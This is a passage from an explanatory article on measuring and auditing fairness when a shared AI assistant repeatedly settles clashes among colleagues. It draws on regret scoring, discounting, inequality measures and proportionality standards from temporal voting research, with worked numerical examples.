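Gumucio and Zhang likewise use synthetic and partly synthetic data. None of the five studies followed the same people through a series of real decisions. The studies show that these loops can occur and under which conditions, but not how common they are or how quickly they develop. Most of the work also compares groups, and the survey calls settings with several stakeholders who have competing interests "largely unexplored".

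### When the numbers improve because people are worse off

A common way to score a lender is to count how many qualified people it refuses. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this score can improve because the refusals harmed people. Suppose a bank refuses 100 qualified people, and going without credit makes 40 of them unqualified. If the bank refuses all 100 again the next year, only 60 count as wrongly refused, so its score improves by 40 percent even though nobody got a loan.

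Plain accuracy has a similar flaw. In one of their simulations, credit scores fell by 150 points after a default and could never rise. As the bank approved more Black applicants, many defaulted and became less qualified. The bank's accuracy then improved because more of its later refusals were correct.

### What the loop could do to a shared assistant

Part of the loop in Carla's team follows from the assistant's own reasoning. In clash 11 it gave Carla the Friday repair because she would finish soonest. Suppose Carla needs three hours for such a repair and Ben needs four, and each repair makes the person who does it 10 percent faster. After Carla has done five repairs, she needs less than two hours and Ben still needs four. The assistant now has a stronger reason to choose Carla, but only because it kept choosing her.

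How Carla would react to losing is a matter of inference, since none of these studies observed people sharing an assistant. She might stop objecting. Suppose her wishes clash with her colleagues' ten times each quarter, and the assistant grants half of the wishes she states and none of those she keeps to herself. If she gradually gives up speaking, the record could look like this:

| Quarter | Wishes Carla states | Actual losses | Recorded losses |
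|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Her actual losses nearly double while her recorded losses fall by 80 percent. Her loss rate wouldn't show the change, because she loses half of the recorded clashes in every quarter. She might also begin to ask only for what she expects to get, and each modest request would then count as a success.

Carla might instead keep objecting but tell the assistant less about her plans and why they matter. The assistant would then have weaker grounds for deciding in her favour, much as a model retrained on less of a group's data serves that group worse. Or she might stop using the assistant. If the record covers only current users, her leaving would raise the average result.

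Carla may also be silent because she is content or busy, or because she has settled things with Ben over lunch. A fall in the number of wishes she states therefore does not prove harm, but it is a good reason to ask her why.

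## Scoring losses and adding them up over time

In Carla's total of 22, every loss counts equally, regardless of how much was at stake or how long ago it happened. An operator can refine how each decision is scored, how scores add up over time and how a summary figure condenses them. Each choice can change who appears to be losing.

### Four ways to score one decision

Suppose each colleague rates the options in points. *Approval* scoring asks only whether the person accepts the outcome. *Regret* measures how far the outcome falls short of the best option that was feasible for that person. If uᵢ(x) is person i's rating of option x, and the assistant chose y, then

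regretᵢ = uᵢ(best feasible option for i) − uᵢ(y).

*Scaled regret* divides this by the person's range, the difference between the highest and lowest ratings they give to anything in the record. *Weighted regret* multiplies scaled regret by a weight for what is at stake, which the team agrees on in advance. Here the weight is 1 for a small matter, 2 for an important one and 5 for anything that takes away someone's days off.

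In the five invented decisions below, Ana's ratings run from 0 to 100, Ben's from 0 to 50 and Carla's from 0 to 20. Each decision disappoints one person and gives the other two their favourite option.

| Decision | Loser | Regret | Scaled regret | Weight | Weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the weekly call | Carla | 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Who takes the minutes | Carla | 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
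| Support inbox in a holiday week | Carla | 8 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Date of the budget review | Ana | 60 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Layout of the team's slides | Ben | 45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

The totals point to three different people:

| Scoring | Ana | Ben | Carla | Biggest loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes not approved | 1 | 1 | 3 | Carla |
| Regret | 60 | 45 | 14 | Ana |
| Scaled regret | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Ben |
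| Weighted regret | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | Carla |

Regret also depends on which options count as feasible. In clash 17, Ana wanted the client review on Tuesday, but the client could come only on Thursday. Ana did not approve the outcome, but her regret is zero because nothing better was available. Counting only feasible options sensibly excludes losses that nobody could have avoided, but it also lets whoever draws up the options hide losses. For example, if the assistant treats all of Carla's preferred slots as unavailable, her regret becomes zero. The record should therefore include the options that the assistant ruled out and its reasons.

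The range has to cover many decisions. In a choice between two options, the loser always gets the worse one, so if the operator calculated the range separately for each choice, every loser's scaled regret would be 1 and the scoring would again only count losses.

### Comparing one person's loss with another's

Ana's 60 points may mean that the budget review mattered a great deal to her, or only that she tends to give high scores. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that preferences alone can't settle this, because the unit in which we measure each person's preferences is arbitrary. It is therefore meaningless to say that the difference between coffee and tea is twice as great for Alice as the difference between beer and vodka is for Bob.

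Some measures need less comparison than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds:

| Comparison between people | Example | Rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Is each person above or below a common line? | Counting the people below the line |
| Level | Is Carla worse off than Ana? | Helping the worst-off person |
| Unit | Does Carla lose more than Ana gains? | Maximising the total |

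Approval scoring makes the weakest assumption, that "I don't accept this" means roughly the same thing to everyone. Comparing totals of these losses still treats every loss as equal, but the team can openly adopt that as a convention, as it might adopt one vote per person.

The zero-one rule scales each person's preferences from 0 for their worst option to 1 for their best. Hausman argued in 1995 that this is the only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied, and that it is unfair. Someone who barely cares about any of the options gets the same scale as someone who cares desperately. Weintraub's *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* disputes that it is the only way. The same paper on normalization proposes equalising the variance of people's ratings instead, so that everyone has an "equal say".

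The two methods can disagree considerably. Suppose Ana rates five of ten meeting slots at 10 and the other five at 0, while Carla rates nine at 10 and one at 0. Under the zero-one rule, each loses 1 when she gets a slot she rated 0. Dividing by the standard deviation gives Ana a loss of 2 and Carla a loss of 3.3. Carla's objection counts for more than each of Ana's because she objects to only one slot.

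Neither method accounts for how much people have come to want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions expensive tastes and adaptive preferences as problems for any comparison based on satisfied desires. Both methods will record many losses for a colleague who is hard to please and few for one who has learned to expect little.

Some economists conclude that nobody can compare feelings between people. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that such comparisons are possible and that questions about equality and distribution require them. Ng uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive as a common unit. An office will probably do better comparing resources, which the encyclopedia describes as easier and less morally troublesome. For example, a Saturday at work is as long for Ana as for Carla. The office can record hours of evening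 work and days of lost leave alongside the ratings, and if the two disagree widely, it has reason to ask people what their ratings mean.

### The incentive to overstate

Once ratings influence decisions, people have a reason to inflate them. Under the largest-total rule, Carla lost every clash because she gained 9 points from getting her way and her colleagues gained 10. She would have won every clash by claiming 11, until Ana and Ben claimed 12.

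After scaling, Carla gains nothing by multiplying all her ratings by ten, but she could still give her favourite option the top rating and everything else a zero. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that any method of putting people's utilities on a common scale is vulnerable to lying if it leads to efficient outcomes and does not make one person a dictator.

Rankings without points have the same weakness. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept any set of rankings, always choose a single winner and can select at least three different options. Every such rule either always follows one person's ranking or sometimes rewards a person for submitting a false one. Majority voting between two options avoids this problem, but not if the assistant also makes up for past losses. Carla could then object to an outcome she doesn't mind in order to have a loss on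 record.

According to the encyclopedia, people often don't know enough to gain by lying. Three colleagues who can see each other's calendars probably have more of the necessary information than voters in a national election. The team can limit the damage by setting the weights before anyone knows who will benefit, or by giving everyone the same number of points for the quarter, so that calling one clash essential leaves fewer points for the others. It could also have a language model label losses from the team's messages, although people may learn to word their messages to influence the labels.

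### Why fairness depends on history

Whether the next decision is fair depends partly on how earlier ones turned out, so scoring each decision separately is not enough, even if every score is perfect. An 8:30 call that Carla dislikes is unremarkable if she picked the time for the last two calls, but hard to defend if the last ten decisions went against her.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes fairness over a sequence as *non-Markovian*. A quantity is Markovian if the present state contains everything needed to determine it. Fairness usually isn't, because it depends on how that state came about. In the paper's running example, a server hands out 24 doughnuts to three children, who eat them at once. Nobody can tell whether the server was fair by looking at the children afterwards, so someone has to remember who got what.

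Equal totals at the end may not be enough either. Suppose two countries will each receive 40,000 vaccine doses over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the next two. Another sends each country 10,000 every month. Under the first plan, people in country B fall ill during the two months it has no vaccine.

### Choosing when to check

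To cover such cases, Alamdari and colleagues split an assessment into three functions. Klassen and colleagues later applied them to AI systems that serve several people.

1. The *status function* takes the history so far and returns one number for each stakeholder, showing how well that person has done.
2. The *filter function* picks out the moments that count, returning 1 if the assessment should include the current moment and 0 if not.
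3. The *extended aggregation function* combines all the stakeholders' numbers from those moments into a single score.

For the assistant that books restaurants for five friends, the status function counts how often each friend has eaten their preferred type of food. The filter returns 1 after every tenth restaurant. The aggregation function is Nash welfare, which multiplies the five counts together and so rewards an even spread.

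Suppose each friend likes a different cuisine, and compare two plans for 20 dinners.

| | Meals each friend liked after 10 dinners | After 20 dinners | Score from both checks | Score from the last check only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 | 1,024 |
| Uneven plan | 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 12 × 1,024 = 12,288 | 1,024 |

The intermediate check shows that three friends had to wait. If one of them had eaten nothing they liked in the first ten dinners, the whole score would have been zero.

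Different filters give the four forms of assessment that Alamdari and colleagues define:

| Form | When to check | Effect on the restaurant assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Only at the end | Rates both plans the same |
| Periodic | After a fixed number of steps | Rewards the steady plan |
| Anytime | After every step | Gives every plan a score of zero |
| Bounded | Whenever a chosen condition holds | Could check each time the group has spent another 1,000 euros |

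The anytime form fails here because the first dinner can suit only one friend. The other four start with zeros, so the product is zero whatever the assistant does later. Klassen and colleagues warn that a high anytime score may be difficult or impossible to achieve. For Carla's team, a bounded check after every ten clashes makes more sense than a weekly one, since some weeks have no clashes and others have six.

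### Letting old losses fade

An operator also has to decide how far back to look. A sliding window of the last 20 clashes counts every loss fully until it is 20 clashes old, then drops it altogether. Discounting is more gradual. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a running memory in which everything old shrinks by the same factor at each step. They apply it to benefits, but it works in the same way for losses:

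Zᵢ(t) = γ × Zᵢ(t − 1) + ℓᵢ(t).

Here ℓᵢ(t) is person i's loss in decision t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the latest decision matters, and with γ = 1 the formula gives the ordinary total. A loss from k decisions ago has weight γᵏ. The weights of all past decisions add up to at most 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which Kumar and Yeoh call the effective window.

| γ | Decisions until a loss counts half | Effective window | Weight of a loss 40 decisions ago |
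|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 10 | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 67% |

The main benefit of discounting is that it keeps the running total bounded. An ordinary total can grow forever, which makes it hard for a learning program to use because the program keeps receiving numbers that are new to it. Kumar and Yeoh trained programs to distribute two items per step among ten recipients, two of whom consistently benefited more from whatever they received. Programs given ordinary totals learned to be fair in episodes of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than programs with no memory. Programs given discounted totals still learned fair policies at that length, although the best discount factor, γ, depended on the measure of fairness.

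This is a good reason to use discounting in an assistant that learns to make decisions, but a much weaker one for detection, because a spreadsheet can hold Carla's total as easily after 40,000 clashes as after 40.

Kumar and Yeoh also argue that people discount the past and forgive old wrongs more readily than recent ones. In their example, Alice receives everything for ten steps because nobody else is there. When Bob joins, a rule that equalises lifetime totals may give him everything until he has caught up, although Alice took nothing from him. Discounting shortens this catch-up period. For a loss record, a more direct solution is to count only the decisions that affected both people.

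Discounting can make old losses fade from the total even if no one has made up for them. Suppose Carla loses ten clashes in a row and γ is 0.9. Those losses add 6.5 to her discounted total. If the three colleagues take strict turns losing from then on, the ten old losses add only 0.8 after another 20 clashes. Her total is then close to her colleagues' totals, even though she has received nothing in return.

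Discounting also hides how long a pattern has lasted. A stakeholder who loses 55 percent of clashes has an expected discounted total of 5.4 after 40 clashes and 5.5 after 400. The undiscounted totals are 22 and 220. An operator looking for systematic sacrifice should therefore keep the full record and use a discounted figure only to show the current situation.

### Summary measures

A manager with a hundred teams can't read every record and will want a few figures for each team. The table gives four common measures for the team's 40 clashes and for the most even split possible. Ana and Ben each got what they wanted 31 times, and Carla 18 times.

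| Measure | Actual record (9, 9, 22) | Even split (13, 13, 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off total | 22 losses | 14 losses |
| Gini coefficient of the losses | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Nash welfare | 17,298 | 18,954 |
| Longest dry spell of the worst-off person | Between 2 and 22 | Between 1 and 14 |

The *worst-off total* is the largest number of losses any one person has. It is easy to understand, but it leaves out everyone else's losses and grows with the length of the record.

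The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1. It adds up the differences between all pairs of people, counting each pair in both directions, and divides by twice the number of people times the total. For the losses 9, 9 and 22, the differences are 0, 13 and 13, so

G = 2 × (0 + 13 + 13) ÷ (2 × 3 × 40) = 52 ÷ 240 = 0.22.

With three people, the highest possible Gini is 0.67, which occurs when one person suffers every loss. The result also depends on whether the operator counts losses or favourable decisions. The favourable decisions, 31, 31 and 18, differ by the same amounts as the losses but have a larger total, 80, so their Gini is 0.11. Anyone who wanted the team to look fairer could halve the Gini by counting favourable decisions instead of losses.

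*Nash welfare* here is the product of each person's number of favourable decisions, 31 × 31 × 18. It falls to zero if someone never gets their way, but less extreme imbalances lower it only mildly. Carla's record lowers it by 9 percent compared with the even split.

The *longest dry spell* is missing from the totals because it depends on the order of the decisions. Carla's 18 favourable decisions leave 19 places for her 22 losses: before them, between them and after them. At least one place must therefore hold two losses, and at most all 22 could have come in a row. These two records would feel very different to Carla, and the other three measures are the same for both. (Some decision rules can cap dry spells in advance.)

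Swapping Carla's losses with Ana's changes none of the first three measures. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, list this property, impartiality, among the desirable features of a welfare function, since a measure of fairness shouldn't favour anyone by name. But it also means that a Gini of 0.22 doesn't reveal who is losing, which leads to trouble when an operator computes it for one window at a time. Suppose the team has 40 clashes in each of three quarters:

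| | Quarter 1 (Ana, Ben, Carla) | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Gini in each quarter | Total | Gini of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating losses | 9, 9, 22 | 22, 9, 9 | 9, 22, 9 | 0.22 | 40, 40, 40 | 0 |
| Fixed losses | 9, 9, 22 | 9, 9, 22 | 9, 9, 22 | 0.22 | 27, 27, 66 | 0.22 |

A chart of the quarterly Gini would show the same flat line for both teams, although one shares the burden over time and the other keeps placing it on Carla. If the window is so short that it covers a single clash, one person has the only loss, so the Gini is 0.67 even if the colleagues take perfect turns. If the window is very long, equal totals can hide a long stretch in which one person kept losing.

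Alamdari and colleagues offer a measure that tracks each person separately. They define a history as unfair to a person at a given moment if that person's status is below the group's average, and they add up each person's distance from the average over time. If we check at the end of each quarter and define status as the number of favourable decisions so far, Carla's distances under fixed losses are −8.7, −17.3 and −26, which add up to −52. Under rotating losses they are −8.7, −4.3 and 0, which add up to −13. This total is negative because Carla lost first and spent two quarters behind, even though everyone ended up equal.

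### Comparing what people received with what they merited

These measures compare people only with one another, as though everyone deserved the same. Researchers studying search rankings have developed a way to account for merit. People who rent out flats or look for work online depend on being near the top of a list, because searchers pay most attention to the first few results. Two hosts with almost equal ratings can't both come first, so no single ranking can give them almost equal attention.

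Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, therefore judge a whole series of rankings, an approach called *amortised fairness*. Over the series, each person's attention should be proportional to their relevance, meaning how well they match the searches. If Aᵢ is the attention person i has accumulated and Rᵢ is their accumulated relevance, with both on the same scale, then

unfairness = |A₁ − R₁| + |A₂ − R₂| + … + |Aₙ − Rₙ|.

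Suppose two hosts have relevance scores of 0.51 and 0.49, and searchers look only at the first result. If the better host comes first in all 100 searches, the hosts receive 100 and 0 units of attention but deserve 51 and 49, so the unfairness is 49 + 49 = 98. If the better host comes first 51 times and the other host 49 times, the unfairness is zero.

An audit of one ranking would miss this. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) proves that within a single ranking, this kind of measure gives its fairest score when the more relevant items come first. But in simulations based on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, Biega and colleagues found that repeating that ranking makes unfairness grow steadily. They used review ratings as relevance and made an assumption about how quickly attention falls with rank. When only the top result received attention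 and their program could reorder the list freely, unfairness returned almost to zero once per cycle, and each cycle lasted as many searches as there were listings. Boston had 3,944 listings, so a host there could wait thousands of searches for a turn at the top even though measured unfairness ended the cycle near zero.

Biega and colleagues acknowledge that their sum ignores how unfairness is spread among individuals. A total of 20 could mean that ten people are each off by 2 units, or that one person is 10 units short and ten others each have one unit too many. *What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, including Biega, 2025) replaces the sum with the largest individual gap. On one data set of about 6,200 people, reordering the rankings to shrink this gap reduced it by 70 percent, compared with 28 percent for the older method. On two other data sets, the methods tied. The new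 method did worse on the sum, so an operator has to choose between protecting the worst-off person and improving the overall figure.

They also question whether more attention is always better. Ranking first in a search with negative connotations can do harm, and a measure that ignores this may make rankings look fairer than they are. An assistant's task log has the same ambiguity. If the operator counts every assignment as an opportunity, Carla's Friday repairs will make her look favoured.

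Other successors replace attention with a measure closer to what people want from it. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) requires accumulated income to be proportional to relevance, since the same amount of attention can earn people different amounts. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) discusses FairCo, a 2020 method that gives people with too little exposure a boost that grows for as long as the shortfall lasts. The paper objects that users don't stay on a platform simply because their exposure has reached a fair target, so a fair share of exposure is only a rough guide to whether the system serves them well.

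A deeper difficulty is that the merit scores can be biased. Biega and colleagues take them from the ranking system itself, and suggest giving everyone equal attention if there is reason to suspect bias. If the assistant in Carla's team scored merit by speed at repairs, Carla would score highly because she has done so many. Her workload would then match her score, and the measured unfairness would be nearly zero.

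## What share of decisions each stakeholder can claim

A loss record shows how much each person has lost, but not how much they should have expected to lose. Comparing losses with merit requires a merit score that everyone trusts, which an office may not have. Sequential social choice, the study of groups that make one decision after another, offers benchmarks that need only a record of which options each person would have accepted.

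### The perpetual voting model

Lackner (2020) introduced the basic model in *Perpetual Voting*. The same n people face a series of decisions, called rounds. Each round has its own set of options, and each person approves at least one of them. The group then chooses one option, knowing everyone's approvals and the group's choices from earlier rounds, but not what later rounds will bring.

Person i's satisfaction after T rounds, satᵢ(T), is the number of decisions they approved. Under approval scoring, every other decision counts as a loss, so Lᵢ(T) = T − satᵢ(T). Carla lost 22 of 40 clashes, so her satisfaction is 18.

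Teh (2026) opens *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* with an AI assistant that plans a week of activities for a group. Teh notes that preference models can supply the approvals, as in virtual democracy, so nobody has to cast actual votes.

### Limits on losing streaks

A decision rule has a dry-spell guarantee of d if nobody can lose d decisions in a row, no matter what each person wants. In symbols, satᵢ(t + d) is always greater than satᵢ(t). Majority choice has no such guarantee. For rules that have one, d usually depends on the size of the group.

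No rule can have a better guarantee than n. If everyone wants something different in every round, each decision suits only one person, so after n − 1 rounds at least one person is still waiting. A rotating dictatorship, in which each person decides in turn, achieves this limit, but Lackner and Maly (2021), in a follow-up also titled *Perpetual Voting*, call it unacceptable because it ignores everyone else's wishes in each round. They show that any rule with the best possible guarantee may have to consider only one person's opinion for arbitrarily many rounds. Two rules that take everyone's wishes into account have guarantees of 2n − 2 and 2n − 1.

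For a team of three, 2n − 2 is 4, so if Carla loses four decisions in a row, a reasonable rule could have prevented it, even if her colleagues opposed her every time. If the assistant can always choose which one of the three loses, the limit should be much stricter, since taking turns would keep anyone from losing twice in a row.

Short losing streaks don't prove that a stakeholder is getting a fair share. A stakeholder who wins every third decision never loses more than two in a row, but still loses two thirds of the time.

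### Shares when wishes never change

*Simple proportionality* sets a share for the easiest case, where there are n people and n rounds, the options stay the same, and each person always approves the same single option. Each person's satisfaction must equal the number of people who approve their option, including themselves. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) gives the example of eight friends who have dinner together every week. Five always want pizza and three always want curry, so over eight weeks they should have pizza five times and curry three times.

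Lackner and Maly extend this to sequences of any length. If sᵢ people share person i's wishes, then after k rounds

satᵢ(k) ≥ ⌊k × sᵢ ÷ n⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is called the lower quota. Suppose the eight friends use a rotating dictatorship and the three curry lovers happen to go first. After eight dinners the totals are right, but after three dinners the pizza lovers have had nothing, although their lower quota is ⌊3 × 5 ÷ 8⌋ = 1.

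### Shares for groups that agree some of the time

Most people's wishes change, and they overlap with different people's at different times. Justified representation accounts for this by giving every possible group a claim, so no one has to define the groups in advance.

A group S *agrees* in a round if there is at least one option that all its members approve. Let β(S) be the number of rounds in which it agrees, and |S| its number of members. In the notation of Elkind, Obraztsova and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, the group's claim, or demand, is

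α(S) = ⌊β(S) × |S| ÷ n⌋.

A group that makes up half the people can claim half of the decisions on which its members agree. The standards differ on which groups have a claim and what satisfies it.

| Standard | Groups with a claim | How to meet the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weak PJR (proportional justified representation) | Those that agree in every round | At least α(S) decisions each have the approval of some member |
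| PJR | Those that agree in any number of rounds | The same |
| Weak EJR (extended justified representation) | Those that agree in every round | At least one member approves α(S) or more decisions |
| EJR | Those that agree in any number of rounds | The same as for weak EJR |

Chandak and colleagues illustrate the difference with four voters and eight rounds:

| | Approves in rounds 1–6 | Approves in rounds 7–8 |
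|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a, b | a, b |
| Voter 2 | a, c | a, c |
| Voter 3 | d | e |
| Voter 4 | d | f |

Voters 1 and 2 agree on *a* in all eight rounds, so together they can claim 8 × 2 ÷ 4 = 4 decisions. Voters 3 and 4 agree on *d* in six rounds, so they can claim 6 × 2 ÷ 4 = 3. Under the weak standards, they have no joint claim because they disagree in the last two rounds. A single voter always agrees with themselves, so each of the four can also claim 8 × 1 ÷ 4 = 2 decisions alone. No other group ever agrees, so no other group has a claim.

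The last two sequences below come from Chandak and colleagues. The first two show what majority choice and the weak standards allow.

| Decisions | Satisfaction of voters 1, 2, 3, 4 | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a, a, a, a, a, a, a | 8, 8, 0, 0 | No | No | No | No |
| d, d, a, a, a, a, a, a | 6, 6, 2, 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| b, b, c, c, d, d, e, f | 2, 2, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
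| d, d, d, d, a, a, a, a | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Majority choice produces the first sequence if it breaks ties alphabetically, since options a and d have two supporters each in the first six rounds. In the second sequence, voters 3 and 4 each get the two decisions they can claim alone, but not the three they can claim together. The third sequence shows a weakness of PJR. Four decisions please either voter 1 or voter 2, which meets the pair's claim under PJR, but neither voter approves more than two. Choosing option a four times would have given each of them four decisions they approve.

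### Why Carla's record passes

Carla's record meets even EJR. Alone, she can claim ⌊40 ÷ 3⌋ = 13 favourable decisions, and she got 18. A pair can claim at most ⌊40 × 2 ÷ 3⌋ = 26, but EJR requires only one member to reach that number, and every pair includes Ana or Ben, who each got 31.

The standard is this lenient because it has to be achievable whatever people want. Suppose all 40 clashes were either-or questions on which Ana and Ben stood together against Carla. As one person in three, she could claim about a third of the decisions, so 18 favourable ones would be more than her proportional share. If the assistant could have picked any of the three to lose each time, an even split would have given her 26 or 27. The same 22 losses can thus be fewer or more than a fair number, and the names of the losers don't settle which. An operator also needs to know which options were available and who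 would have accepted each one. (Both figures give the three colleagues equal weight.)

Uncontested decisions make the standard even more lenient. Suppose the assistant also made 360 decisions that pleased all three colleagues. Carla's claim would rise to ⌊400 ÷ 3⌋ = 133, but she would already have 360 favourable decisions, so EJR would hold even if she lost all 40 conflicts. Lackner warns that people could manipulate a voting process by adding uncontroversial items to the agenda, and proposes that unanimous decisions should not affect any others. For the same reason, an auditor should apply these standards only to the conflicts.

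### What no rule can avoid

No decision rule can always meet the reasonable-sounding claim that a person should get their way about half the time if half the group shares their view each time. Lackner shows how far short of this a person can fall. Suppose eight people answer three either-or questions, and each has a different one of the eight possible sets of answers. Every answer has four supporters, but whatever the group decides, one person wanted the opposite on all three questions. In the same setup with ten questions and 1,024 people, someone loses all ten, although half the group agreed with them each time. An auditor who searches a large user base for the longest losing streak may therefore find an alarming one under any decision rule.

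The ordinary standards multiply a group's share of the population by the number of rounds in which its members agree, because claims based on size alone can be impossible to meet. *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting* (Phillips, Elkind and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 12 people and six rounds. In round 1 they form three blocks of four, each with its own favourite. In every later round, all 12 want different things. A pair is a sixth of the 12 people, so suppose that any pair that agrees at least once could claim one of the six decisions for one of its members. Round 1 can satisfy only one block. In each of the other two blocks, at most one person can go without a favourable decision, because any two who did would be a pair with an unmet claim. Six more people therefore need a favourable decision, but only five rounds remain, and each can satisfy only one person.

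Not knowing future rounds also limits what a rule can guarantee. Elkind and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee EJR if it must decide each round before seeing the next, even if it knows how many rounds there will be. Chandak and colleagues show that PJR is achievable under these conditions, using a rule that divides the burden of each decision among its supporters. An assistant that settles clashes as they arise can therefore always meet PJR, but it may be unable to avoid failing EJR. A rule that guarantees PJR without knowing when the sequence will end also meets it after every round, so an auditor can check for it after any round.

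### The conflict number

Kozachinskiy and colleagues ask whether any rule can keep everyone's losses low, and find that the answer depends on how often people's wishes are incompatible. They measure this with the *conflict number* C. If each round has at most k options, C is the largest number of rounds in which any one group of up to k people has no option that suits all of them.

If there are at least k people, no rule can guarantee that everyone loses fewer than C ÷ k times. To prove this, suppose that in each of the first C rounds, person 1 rejects only option 1, person 2 rejects only option 2, and so on up to person k. Everyone else accepts every option, and after round C these k people do too. Whatever the group chooses, exactly one of the k people loses in each of the first C rounds. Together they lose C times, so at least one of them loses C ÷ k times or more.

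The same counting works for any record. If a group of m people had incompatible wishes in c rounds, at least one member lost in each of those rounds, so some member lost at least c ÷ m times. An auditor can calculate this minimum before blaming anyone. In each invented team below, the person who lost most often lost 22 times.

| Team | Decisions | Clashes | Minimum for the biggest loser | Actual losses | Share of all decisions lost |
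|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people who always disagree | 44 | 44 | 22 | 22 | 50% |
| Ana, Ben and Carla | 40 | 40 | 14 | 22 | 55% |
| Five people who usually agree | 400 | 30 | 6 | 22 | 5.5% |

A raw loss count therefore means little until the auditor compares it with the number of clashes. In the first team, nobody could have done better for the person with 22 losses. The third team has by far the lowest loss rate, but one of its five members lost 22 of the 30 disputed decisions.

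Losses above the minimum are a reason to look further, but they don't prove that the decisions were wrong, because the minimum may have been unachievable. If satisfying Carla in clash 3 would have disappointed both Ana and Ben, it would have replaced one loss with two.

A person can also lose constantly without having a regular opponent. Kozachinskiy and colleagues describe a group in which one person always wants pizza, a different pair wants curry each week, and everyone else accepts either. With 81 people and 40 weeks, the pizza lover loses every vote by two to one, although no two people clash more than once. If the group had eaten pizza every week, each of the other 80 people would have gone without their choice only once. An auditor who looked only for repeated conflicts between the same two people would miss this.

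Decision rules can protect everyone better when conflicts are rare. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that if the number of options stays fixed and the conflict number grows more slowly than the number of rounds, some rule can keep everyone's losses to a shrinking share of all decisions, as long as the group is not enormous. Neither majority choice nor always helping the person with the most losses achieves this.

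### Checking a finished record

An auditor often needs to check whether a finished sequence of decisions meets one of these standards. The obvious method is to calculate every group's claim and compare it with what the group's members got. But n people form 2ⁿ − 1 groups, which is 7 for a team of three, 1,023 for a department of 10, and more than a billion for 30 people.

Elkind and colleagues prove that checking PJR, EJR or their weak forms is coNP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once someone identifies the neglected group, but no known method can quickly rule out such a group in every case, and probably none exists. The same is true of plain justified representation (JR), which requires only that at least one member of any group with a claim of one or more gets at least one favourable decision. In an ordinary committee election, by contrast, JR is easy to check. To prove the result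 for weak JR, they construct voting records in which finding a neglected group amounts to finding a large set of people in a network who all know one another, which is a well-known hard problem. Checking the full standards remains hard even if every round has only two options.

They also identify cases that are easier:

- If there are few people, a program can check them all, however long the record is.
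- A program can also manage if there are few rounds and few options.
- All the standards are quick to check if preferences are monotonic, meaning that anyone who approves an option continues to approve it in later rounds. This happens, for example, when new options appear over time but none disappear and nobody changes their mind.
- JR is quick to check if there are only two options in each round and everyone approves at least one.

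In the last case, the auditor need only check the people who lost every time. They must all have wanted the rejected option in each round, so they form a single group that always agrees. After 20 either-or decisions among 100 people, that group has a claim if 20 × |S| ÷ 100 is at least 1, so five such people are enough to show a violation.

Checking a small team like Carla's takes little computing time, because a program would have to examine only 280 combinations (7 groups over 40 clashes). Rounding is a bigger problem because it removes small claims. In a team of ten, a single person can claim nothing until the tenth decision, so a record of fewer than ten decisions can pass even if that person has lost every time.

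Newer standards avoid the search through all groups. Phillips and colleagues introduced EJR+, which is stronger than EJR but quick to check. In September 2026 Teh went further with FJR+ (full justified representation+), which gives credit for partial agreement. The check works as follows:

1. Choose a target level b, and collect everyone with fewer than b favourable decisions.
2. For each round, find the largest number of these people who approve the same option.
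3. Add up these numbers. If the total is more than n × b, the record fails, because at least one of these people should have reached level b.
4. Repeat for every level from 1 up to the number of rounds. (Exact ties need an extra rule.)

If the group chooses option a in every round of the eight-round example and b = 3, voters 3 and 4 each have fewer than three favourable decisions. Both approve option d in six rounds, and they want different things in the last two, so the total is 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14. This is more than 4 × 3 = 12, so the record fails the check. The check also identifies voters 3 and 4 as the neglected group and shows that one of them should have had at least three favourable decisions. It examines at most one group per level, so 40 decisions affecting 1,000 people require examining at most 40 groups.

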